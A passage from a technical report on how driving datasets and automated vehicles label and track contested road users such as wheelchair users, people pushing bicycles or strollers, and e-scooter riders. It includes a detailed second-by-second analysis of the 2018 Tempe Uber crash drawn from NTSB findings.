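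As in the traffic codes, only a person pushing a bicycle gets the same label in every dataset. Labels vary most for wheelchair users. Depending on the dataset, a wheelchair user is a rider, a pedestrian or a distractor, or the annotator decides. Three of these treatments can apply to the same Cityscapes photograph.

### One detector, three scores

Suppose a detector reports ten pedestrians in one image, and its developers score it under three different rules. Six of the ten are people walking, and the detector missed no one else who was walking. The other four are an e-scooter rider, a wheelchair user, a poster and a reflection in a shop window.

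| What the detector reported | Only walkers are correct | Riders don't count | Riders and likenesses don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 walkers | 6 correct | 6 correct | 6 correct |
| E-scooter rider and wheelchair user | 2 wrong | left out | left out |
| Poster and reflection | 2 wrong | 2 wrong | left out |
| Precision | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | 6 ÷ 6 = 100% |

Braun and colleagues offer the first two rules and use the second by default. The third is the WiderPerson rule, if its annotators treat both of these people as riders. Someone comparing the published figures might buy the detector with 100% over the one with 75%, although both figures come from the same program.

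The effect also appears on real data, but it is smaller because most people there are ordinary walkers. When Braun and colleagues switched from the second rule to the stricter first rule, the miss rate of an unchanged detector rose from 9.4% to 11.0%. The rate rose because the stricter rule counted more detections as false, so the detector had to report fewer objects to stay within the same limits on false detections.

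If the detector had missed the wheelchair user, the error would not have affected any of the three pedestrian scores. It would have affected only a separate score for riders, which in most cities would be based mostly on cyclists.

### Training on several datasets at once

Wheelchair users and scooter riders are rare in any single dataset, so engineers have good reason to combine several. If they pool the images without reconciling the labels, they train the detector on contradictory examples of these people.

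Suppose that a pooled set contains 100 wheelchair users who look much alike. Thirty are labeled "pedestrian", and the other 70 have no box, so training treats them as background. The detector cannot tell the two groups apart and gives everyone the same score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The usual training penalty (cross-entropy) is −ln(*s*) for each of the 30 and −ln(1 − *s*) for each of the 70. The total is smallest when 30/*s* = 70/(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 0.30. If the car acts only on scores above 0.5, it will report none of the 100 because most of them had no box, even though nobody chose that result.

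Braun and colleagues note that images from KITTI and EuroCity Persons differ visibly in colour and style. A network trained on both might pick up on such differences and apply each dataset's labelling rule to that dataset's images. It would then do well on both tests, but nobody would know which rule it would follow with the camera on a new car.

Detectors transfer poorly between datasets, but the experiments that show this don't show how much of the problem is due to differing definitions. On CityPersons, a detector trained on EuroCity Persons had a miss rate of 22.5%, against 17.2% for one trained on CityPersons itself. Training on EuroCity Persons first and CityPersons afterwards lowered the miss rate to 14.9%. Training in sequence uses the images from both datasets but fits the detector last to the labelling rules of the second.

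Datasets also differ in their cameras and the shapes of their boxes, and these differences may matter more than the class rules. Cityscapes and InfraParis have almost the same rules, but the best network that Franchi and colleagues trained on Cityscapes averaged 81% across all classes on Cityscapes and 63% on InfraParis. The same type of network averaged 71% on InfraParis when they trained it on InfraParis images.

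Engineers can remove the most obvious contradictions before they pool datasets. Narrow classes are easy to merge into broad ones, as Metwaly and colleagues did with persons and riders. Engineers can also mark the posters in EuroCity Persons as ignore regions, to match CityPersons. They can do the same for the riders in InfraParis who have outlines but no boxes, so that training no longer treats a wheelchair user as background. But these conversions can't separate the wheelchair users in InfraParis from the motorcyclists, so annotators would have to go back to the images to do that.

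## The 2018 Tempe crash, in which the label kept changing

Traffic codes and annotators disagree about most contested road users, but they generally treat someone pushing a bicycle as a person on foot. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car had detected her but never labelled her a pedestrian. It was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

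Uber gave the car's recorded data to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the label changed and what path the system predicted each time, so readers can trace a label's effect from detection to braking.

### The labels, second by second

The system could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It chose by combining data from radar, lidar and cameras. These are the labels it gave Herzberg:

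| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all the later labels) | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, next to the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates several times between vehicle and other | alternates between staying still and following the left lane |
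| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The sensors were working, and radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. The system tracked an object at her position until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road.

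The NTSB does not establish why the classifier failed, noting only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Herzberg was pushing the bicycle on her left, the side away from the car, so the lidar would have received points from a person in front of a bicycle seen side-on. On the recording from the system's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, so the camera probably contributed little to the earlier labels. These conditions may partly explain the label "bicycle", which was at least half right, but "vehicle" is harder to explain.

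### How the system lost track of a steady walk

Herzberg crossed at a brisk and fairly constant pace. When radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. The car hit her roughly 9 metres farther on, in the right-hand lane. Her average speed between those two points works out at about 1.6 metres per second.

This kind of motion is easy to forecast. A program can calculate a velocity from two positions and the time between them, then extend the line. In the 2.6 seconds between the first lidar detection and the first "bicycle" label, Herzberg moved about 4 metres towards the car's lane. Extending that line for another 2.6 seconds puts her in front of the car.

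Uber's system did something more complicated, in which the label played a large part:

1. It gave the object a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally get the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal.
2. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its past positions) to generate possible paths.
3. If the label had just changed, it ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new.
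4. It compared the predicted path with the car's own. It assumed that an "other" object would stay still, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way.

When the label changed, the system treated Herzberg as a new object with only one recorded position, which is not enough to calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label then stayed the same, the system again had a short history of her positions, but it also assigned her a goal and therefore predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

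The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for discarding the history. One plausible reason is that a change of label can mean the tracker has jumped from one object to another, such as from a parked car to a person stepping out from behind it, and the old positions would then give a false speed. But a label can also change because the classifier is unsure about a single object, as it was here. Autoware's tracker has a similar weakness by default.

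The lost history is only part of the explanation. The system kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so no label change erased Herzberg's history while she walked nearly 2 metres sideways. The system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB cautions that the real prediction process used more factors than its timeline lists, but the system seems to have relied more on the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than on the movement its sensors had measured. Keeping the history might not have been enough unless the system also gave it more weight.

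When the label changed back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was already partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer around her on the right, which would have made sense for a stationary object. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan directed the car into her path. At 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

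### One second without braking

Even then, the system did not brake for her. Uber's software limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. It also limited jerk, the rate at which the deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second.

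Uber told investigators that it had added this one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. An experimental system can report a hazard where none exists, and the car might then brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system would check the hazard and calculate another path, and the operator could take control.

The operator got no alert until the end of the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's timeline. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead describes the system as suppressing the brakes and alerting her at the same time.

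After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if the car could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and Uber relied on the operator when a collision was unavoidable. In Tempe, the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

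### Whether the car could have stopped

Suppose the system had correctly predicted Herzberg's path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first labelled her a bicycle. The car was travelling at 44.6 mph (19.94 m/s). Its stopping distance under Uber's limits has two parts.

- **Building up the brakes.** At 5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s in that time, which leaves 15.04 m/s. It travels 19.94 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.6 metres.
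- **Braking at the limit.** From 15.04 m/s, the car needs another 15.04² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.2 metres to stop.

The car needed about 42 metres to stop. Adding up the distances from the recorded speeds shows that it had just under 50 metres left. As a check, the NTSB puts the car about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact. It covered about 26 metres in the next 1.3 seconds, which leaves 48. Either way, the car could have stopped within both limits with 6 to 8 metres to spare, so the one-second suppression would not have applied.

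This margin is thin, because the calculation assumes that the brakes respond immediately, and at that speed the car covers 8 metres in 0.4 seconds. But Herzberg was walking out of the car's path, so it only had to arrive a little later, not stop completely.

The SUV came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its system was driving. Volvo simulated how that feature would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In 17 of them, braking 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the car enough for her to get past. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which makes the result optimistic. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

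When Uber's system registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had only 22 metres left. The same calculation gives a stopping distance of about 40 metres, so the system correctly calculated that it could not stop within its limits. The last moment it could have done so was about 2.2 seconds before impact, so the forecast came roughly one second too late.

Uber chose the limits, and the car could brake harder than they allowed. Police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 43.2 mph stops in about 21 metres, just less than the distance left 1.2 seconds before impact. Brakes take time to reach full force, so braking this hard would probably not have prevented the collision, but the impact would have been much slower.

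Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little. If the system had started braking at 1.2 seconds within its existing limits, the braking force would still have been building when the car reached Herzberg, and the car would have hit her at roughly 32 to 35 mph instead of 39. The limit on jerk mattered more. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

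### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

Many accounts of the crash say that the system could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. According to an NTSB document quoted in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* (McCausland, 2019), the system could not "classify an object as a pedestrian unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum repeats the explanation. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

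This is an understandable mistake, because the investigators' wording encouraged it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document released before the final report, attributes the missing label to Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk. The final report has a nearly identical sentence below its timeline.

The final report's more detailed description of the software contradicts that sentence. The system could detect and label pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It might still predict from their measured velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

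The two versions point to different repairs. If the classifier could not recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, engineers would need to fix it. If the system could recognise them but did not expect them to cross, engineers would also need to fix the path prediction. The correct version also suggests that the missing goal mattered less than the unstable label. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the system could have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement, without assuming anything about where she wanted to go.

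Some figures in circulation are also out of date. Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings, in which the sensors detected Herzberg about 6 seconds before impact, the system first labelled her an "unknown object", and it calculated that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report changed the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds and the first label to "vehicle".

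### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then, it had changed several parts of the system that had failed in Tempe:

- **Tracking history.** The system now uses all of an object's earlier positions to predict its path, even if the label changes.
- **Goals.** It can give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
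- **Emergency braking.** It no longer suppresses braking for a second, and it brakes in an emergency even if it can only reduce the severity of the collision.
- **Jerk.** The limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. From 44.6 mph, this shortens the stopping distance from about 42 metres to 32, if the limit on deceleration stays the same.
- **Volvo's safety features.** The car's own collision warning and automatic braking stay on. Uber had originally disabled them because their radars used the same frequencies as its own, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. It changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on such a rule.

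The change to tracking history is the most relevant to contested road users, because it makes the forecast depend less on a label that may be wrong.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new software would have detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted that she was crossing into the car's path, started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, and avoided her.

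This result is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had studied closely. The new software also included other changes, so the result does not show how much each one contributed. In particular, it barely tests whether retaining the history is enough when the label is wrong, because the new software got the label right with 88 metres to go. A more informative test would force the label to keep changing, as it did in the crash, and check whether the system still predicts that she will cross.

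The evidence on false alarms, Uber's reason for suppressing the brakes, has a similar problem. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after it removed the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. At lower speeds, a car has more time to check a hazard before it needs to brake hard.

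### How much the labelling explains

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the labelling, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed that failure to distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before.

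An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The investigators estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Four days after the crash, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test probably overstates how far away an operator would have seen Herzberg. Still, it suggests that she was visible much earlier than the dark dashcam video implies.

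The NTSB also held Uber responsible for the conditions in which the operator worked. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving group had a technical safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The final report lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from its poor safety culture. It also lists Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross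 there while impaired by drugs.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects to this ranking. He argues that the operator's loss of attention was a predictable result of the job Uber had given her, and that the NTSB should not have named her as the probable cause. He also complains that the contributing factors leave out the driving system itself. He is right about the wording of that list, but the NTSB's separate findings include the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The NTSB treated this as a known kind of limitation that Uber failed to manage.

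The labels and the rules attached to them explain most of what the software did wrong before the emergency. For 4.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg, the car did not brake to avoid her, because the system kept replacing the evidence of her movement with assumptions based on the latest label. A correct and steady label would probably have prevented the crash. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it too, and Volvo's automatic braking might have, but the labelling does not explain why those safeguards were missing.

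The NTSB treats wrong labels as an expected failure in an experimental system, which developers should plan for. Uber had good reason to plan for this failure because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported meeting people who crossed away from crosswalks, and its training course taught operators to watch for them.

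## People pushing, pulling or carrying things

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, and people also push strollers and shopping carts, pull suitcases, carry umbrellas and large boxes, and walk dogs on the road. Few would dispute that these people are pedestrians. But what they bring with them changes their shape and often the way they move, so engineers and annotators have to decide whether to include it in the pedestrian's bounding box.

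### What the sensors receive

An object that a person pushes, pulls or carries changes the person's outline in a camera image. A stroller can hide the legs of the person behind it, a large box can hide the torso, and an umbrella can hide the head. Zhang and colleagues note that detectors often treat people with such objects as background or put them in the wrong class.

Lidar records only where surfaces are, so a parent and a stroller can appear as one long cluster of points with no clear boundary. The cluster is also sparse. Based on the totals in *data card nuScenes*, labelled strollers in the nuScenes driving recordings average roughly 8 lidar points each, and adults 10. According to Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, this is too few for even humans to recognise a stroller. Detectors often get more points by combining several successive sweeps.

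Radar measures distance and the speed at which a surface approaches or recedes. Metal reflects radar more strongly than skin or clothing, so the return from a shopping cart or bicycle can be stronger than the return from the person pushing it. An umbrella's fabric adds almost nothing to the return. Turning wheels and swinging legs produce a range of measured speeds around walking pace. The detection results below come from lidar and cameras only, so they don't show whether radar would help.

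### One box or two

Suppose a parent is waiting at the edge of a road, facing it, with a stroller in front. The parent takes up 0.6 metres from front to back, and the stroller adds another 1.0 metre.

If the detector draws one box around a parent and the stroller they are pushing, the car will keep its distance from the stroller. But the centre of this box is half a metre in front of the parent's centre. If the detector includes the stroller in one frame and leaves it out of the next, the centre jumps by that distance. At ten frames per second, the jump looks like a speed of 5 metres per second until the tracker smooths it out. The box also looks the same whichever end the parent is at, so it doesn't show whether someone is pushing a stroller into the road or pulling a cart out of it. Waymo's *utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) points out that even a box around one pedestrian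 doesn't show whether they are standing or sitting.

If the bounding box for a parent with a stroller covers only the parent, the stroller sticks out a metre beyond it. Autoware's minimum side gap for a stationary pedestrian is 0.5 metres, so on a narrow street the planned path could run through the front half of the stroller.

Separate boxes for the person and the stroller give both positions, but the stroller's box also needs a class. Autoware has no class for strollers, so it might label the stroller "unknown", which has a default gap of minus 0.2 metres. Unless something links the two boxes, the planner receives a pedestrian beside an unidentified object, even though the stroller may have a child in it.

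Bagwell, Das and O'Neal (2021), in *Pedestrians With Objects*, a patent application from Zoox, propose three boxes: one for the person, one for the object and one around both. This is probably the best arrangement, because the planner can measure its side gap from the outer box while the path predictor uses the person's position. They describe how to build it:

1. Annotators draw the person's box and the outer box. Software finds the longest side of the outer box and assigns the space between the person and the far end to the object.
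2. Because such objects are rare, the training program gives their lidar points extra weight. It also merges strollers, suitcases, umbrellas and carts into a single class.
3. On the road, the tracker keeps a score for each pedestrian, which rises whenever the detector finds an object close by. Above a threshold, the tracker confirms the link, so it need not depend on a single frame.
4. The tracker can average the object's position relative to the person over time, which steadies the boxes.

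The first step suits a stroller or a suitcase, which is in front of or behind the person. It suits a walked bicycle less well, because the bicycle is beside the person, and it doesn't suit an umbrella at all. The merged class also doesn't distinguish strollers from suitcases, which matters because only a stroller is likely to contain a child. The two are separate in the nuScenes labels, where strollers come under "human.pedestrian" and carts and luggage are movable objects.

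A car usually can't detect whether a stroller is occupied, so it should be required to treat every stroller as occupied, including one whose parent has let go of it. As a result, it will give some empty strollers a little extra room.

Bagwell and colleagues describe a design without test results, and a patent application is weak evidence of what a company's cars actually do.

### Dogs and other companions

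Bagwell and colleagues count an object as part of the pedestrian if it is attached to the person and changes their shape, and if the person controls its path. The object can also restrict the person's movement. Someone with a stroller may be unable to go up or down a kerb, and someone with a suitcase may walk more slowly.

A dog on a lead fails the second condition because it can move freely within the lead's length. A child holding an adult's hand may also fall outside the definition. Each therefore needs its own box and forecast, which seems right, since a dog can run into the road while its owner stands still.

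Recognising that a lead joins a dog to its owner is useful to an automated car, because the dog can't get farther from its owner than the lead allows, and the car must not drive between them, although it could pass between two strangers standing equally far apart. The lead is often too thin for the sensors to detect, so the system may have to infer it from how the dog and owner move together.

Annotators can record the link between a person and an object if their file format allows it. The standards body ASAM's concept paper for its OpenLABEL format includes relations between objects, such as a pedestrian and a bicycle. The attribute that Metwaly and colleagues use shows that a person is pushing or dragging something but doesn't identify the object.

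### How well detectors find strollers

The standard nuScenes benchmark does not score strollers, animals, or the class for carts, luggage and bins, so a detector that misses every stroller could still rank first. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists all these classes as "void".

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) and *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) have since scored detectors on 18 classes, which include strollers and carts but not animals. Both report average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall across all confidence levels. A detection counts as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the centre of the annotator's box, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

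| Detector | Sensors | Adult | Stroller | Carts, luggage and bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, original design | lidar | 81.2 | 0.1 | 21.7 |
| CenterPoint, modified by Ma and colleagues | lidar | 86.9 | 8.7 | 36.8 |
| CMT | lidar and camera | 87.7 | 0.9 | 34.1 |
| FOMO-3D | lidar and camera | 90.7 | 40.1 | 50.0 |
| Late fusion by Ma and colleagues | lidar and camera | 89.2 | 45.4 | 57.2 |

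The best stroller score is about half the score for adults, but it is still a large improvement on 2022, when Peri and colleagues raised the stroller score from 0.1 to 31.6.

Ma and colleagues trained a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and combined their results. Their program projects each lidar box onto the camera image and looks for an overlapping camera detection. If the two have different class labels, it keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label. It discards camera detections that have no lidar match, so it loses any stroller that only the camera detector found.

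Recognition appears to be a bigger problem than detection. When Ma and colleagues replaced the camera detections with the annotators' boxes and labels, the average score for the rarest classes, including strollers, rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector had evidently found many of these objects without identifying them correctly. More lidar points also help. The score was 53.4 for the half of the strollers with the most points and 32.7 for the other half.

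These scores are weak evidence of whether a detector can separate a stroller from the person pushing it. In the example above, the parent's centre is 0.8 metres from the stroller's, so a "stroller" box drawn around the parent would count as correct under three of the four distance limits.

The sample is also small. The dataset has 1,072 stroller boxes, compared with 208,240 for adults. Hetzel and colleagues give its frame rate as two frames per second, so a stroller that stays in view for ten seconds accounts for 20 boxes. At that rate, the dataset would contain about 54 strollers, and only some of them are in the test set. A few strollers could easily account for the gap between 40.1 and 45.4.

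Neither of the two best methods is ready for use in a car. The late-fusion method takes 360 milliseconds per frame on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres. Yang and colleagues say their method does not run in real time and is better suited to labelling recordings.

Evidence from other datasets is thinner. On Argoverse 2, *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives CenterPoint scores of 0.5 for strollers, 3.9 for dogs and 46.5 for pedestrians. CenterPoint is an old baseline that also did badly on nuScenes strollers, so newer detectors may do much better. *STELLAR* (2026) tested larger models on an internal set of difficult classes that includes strollers, animals and traffic cones. The average score improved by 5.5% when the model grew from 25 to 96 million parameters, and by 7.9% when it grew to 483 million. That average doesn't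 show how much of the gain came from strollers.

Neither public dataset has a class for a person under an umbrella, a person with a large load or a person walking a bicycle, so no detector has a score for these cases. Argoverse 2 separates "bicyclist" from "pedestrian" and "bicycle", but a detector can get a perfect score on either dataset without determining whether a person on foot is pushing a bicycle or walking past it. There also seems to be no published figure for how often a system links a person to the right object.

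### From walking to riding

A person walking a bicycle can become a cyclist within seconds. Suppose someone walking at 1.4 metres per second gets on and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Three seconds later, they are moving at 4.4 metres per second and have covered 8.7 metres. A forecast based on walking pace would predict only 4.2 metres, an error of 4.5 metres, which is wider than a typical traffic lane.

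The opposite mistake is also dangerous, as in Tempe, where Uber's system expected a walked bicycle to follow the lane.

Someone pushing a bicycle is hard to distinguish from someone riding one by position alone. Hetzel and colleagues' roadside system recognises a cyclist when the box around a person and the box around a bicycle overlap by more than a set amount. Someone pushing a bicycle can also meet this condition, so the system combines the classifier's output with how well its walking and cycling models fit the person's movement. This is sensible, but speed helps only after the person has accelerated.

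Posture can give an earlier signal, but its usefulness depends on which posture the rule uses. Under the Cityscapes rule, someone standing beside a bicycle with both legs on the same side of it is a person, not a rider. But many cyclists start by putting one foot on a pedal, pushing off with the other and swinging a leg over once the bicycle is rolling. For a second or so, they count as people on foot while moving faster than walking pace. Some cyclists dismount by reversing these steps.

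It would be better to define the change as an interval with a visible event at each end. *Smart Device based Initial Movement Detection of Cyclists using Convolutional Neuronal Networks* (2018) offers a model. Its 49 volunteers cycled through a junction with phones in their pockets, and the researchers divided each of 84 starts into "waiting", "starting" and "moving". A detection counted as correct if it came during the "starting" phase and as a false alarm if it came earlier. The experiment covered only cyclists setting off, but the same scoring would work for people getting on after a walk.

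The events should be visible to annotators. *Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users* (2018) describes a set of pedestrian recordings with labels for the moments when a heel leaves the ground and comes down again. It also notes that cyclists typically need more time and distance than pedestrians to speed up and slow down, which is a reason to allow them a longer interval.

A requirement for someone getting on or off a bicycle should settle at least these points:

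- **Start and end.** Getting on could start when a foot goes onto a pedal or a leg lifts over the frame, and end when both feet are on the pedals. Getting off could start when a leg comes back over the frame and end when both feet are walking.
- **Scoring.** Within the interval, either label is correct. After it, the detector has a fixed time, such as half a second, before the old label counts as an error.
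- **Prediction.** Throughout the interval, the system forecasts both a walking path and a cycling path, and the car plans for both.
- **Identity.** The person keeps the same track and tracking history when the label changes, even if the system merges the boxes for the person and the bicycle into one for a cyclist.
- **Right of way.** Where the law favours people on foot, the car yields from the start of a dismount, although it should still expect cycling speed until the person slows down.

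Testers also need recordings with enough labelled frames. At the nuScenes rate of two frames per second, someone who takes a second and a half to get on a bicycle appears in about three frames, too few to check a half-second limit. Hetzel and colleagues recorded at 25 frames per second, which would give about 37. The OpenLABEL concept covers both parts of the label, with "events" for single instants and "actions" for intervals. Researchers would still have to collect and label enough recordings of people getting on and off bicycles, since there appears to be no published measurement of how quickly a driving system detects the change.

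## Riders of scooters, skateboards and other small devices

An e-scooter rider, unlike a cyclist, looks much like a pedestrian. The rider stands upright, and from the front the scooter adds only a thin post, a handlebar and a small wheel to the rider's outline. A skateboard adds even less. Zhang and colleagues describe scooter and skateboard users as difficult to distinguish from moving pedestrians, and difficult to track because they are so agile.

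E-scooter riders travel at speeds closer to a cyclist's than a pedestrian's. Pazzini, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *New Micromobility Means of Transport*, used a hidden radar to measure 204 e-scooters on six streets in Trondheim, Norway. The e-scooters averaged 15.4 km/h and ranged from 9 to 27 km/h. The paper cites studies in Sweden and Italy that found average cycling speeds of about 12 to 26 km/h, and a study of pedestrians at crossings who moved at 2 to 8.5 km/h. Even the slowest rider in Trondheim was slightly faster than the fastest of those pedestrians. Riders were only a little slower on sidewalks, where they averaged 14.6 km/h, than on the roadway, where they averaged 17.2 km/h. Some e-scooters can reach 45 km/h, according to Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*.

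### How far a rider gets in two seconds

*Suggestions and Comparisons of Two Algorithms*, a study of Bluetooth traffic sensors in Istanbul, uses an average walking speed of 1.5 metres per second and gives e-scooters a range of 19 to 24 km/h, or about 5 to 7 m/s. In two seconds, a person walking at that average speed covers 3 metres, while a rider at 6 m/s covers 12. If an automated car classifies the rider as someone walking, its prediction of her position two seconds ahead will be 9 metres short. For a rider at the Trondheim average of 4.3 m/s, the error is more than 5 metres.

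Suppose this rider is on the sidewalk, about to ride over a crosswalk, and is 12 metres from the point where her path will cross the car's. The car is 25 metres from that point and travelling at 45 km/h (12.5 m/s), so both will reach it in 2 seconds. If the system assumes she is moving at walking pace, it predicts that she will arrive in 8 seconds, 6 seconds after the car. Under the example settings for Autoware's crosswalk module, a car that would arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian doesn't plan a stop, so the car drives on and hits her.

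At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needs about 11 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while the brakes build up force. It could therefore stop in time if it recognised her speed at once. After one second of driving on the wrong assumption, it has only 12.5 metres left, which is probably not enough.

A tracker that has followed the rider for a while will have measured her speed, and a planner that uses the measurement will avoid this mistake. The assumed speed matters most when the system has no tracking history, such as when she rides out from behind a parked van. It can also matter later if the path predictor gives the label more weight than the measured motion, as happened when Ivanovic and colleagues relabelled cars as pedestrians.

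A car could avoid the problem by assuming that every pedestrian might move at 6 m/s, but a planner that kept out of everywhere they could reach would often be unable to move. A person who can go in any direction at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square metres after two seconds. At 6 m/s the circle covers about 452 square metres, 16 times as much. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of two automated cars at a zebra crossing, neither of which can proceed because the system overestimates where one pedestrian could go. The larger circle also describes a rider poorly, because a rider can't reverse direction at once at that speed. A forecast made for riders would reach farther ahead and exclude most of the area behind them.

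Excessive caution can also cause crashes. After investigating hard braking by Zoox's automated vehicles, NHTSA concluded that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. According to a chronology Zoox filed with NHTSA, one of its test vehicles in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind.

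### What Waymo's earlier tests missed

In 2022, Waymo was extending its driverless service from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to two denser areas, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues describe how its engineers compared driving data from these places to find situations that their existing tests did not cover. Test vehicles encountered people on scooters and skateboards 8 to 9 times as often in the two dense areas as in Chandler, and encountered riders who were both close (within 3 metres) and fast (above 5 m/s) 17 times as often. Each encounter in the dense areas was therefore about twice as likely to involve a close, fast rider.

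The Chandler tests already included riders who travelled along the road like vehicles and riders who used crosswalks like pedestrians. They did not adequately cover riders who started across in a crosswalk and then suddenly left it, or who rode the wrong way along the road. Both gaps would make sense if the test designers had sorted riders into "like a vehicle" and "like a pedestrian", since a rider who swerves out of a crosswalk switches from one to the other mid-test.

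Waymo's engineers staged the crosswalk manoeuvre on a closed course. To make it harder, they parked a pickup truck near the junction to hide the scooter from the car. They added such scenes to a test set of more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's system met its target of doing at least as well as a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver on both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues don't give a separate result for scooter and skateboard riders, so the totals could hide a weakness with these riders.

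Their terminology illustrates the problem. They call these riders "pedestrians on scooters and skateboards", but also write that the system must distinguish them from "ambulatory" pedestrians to predict their speed and intentions.

### How well detectors recognise e-scooter riders

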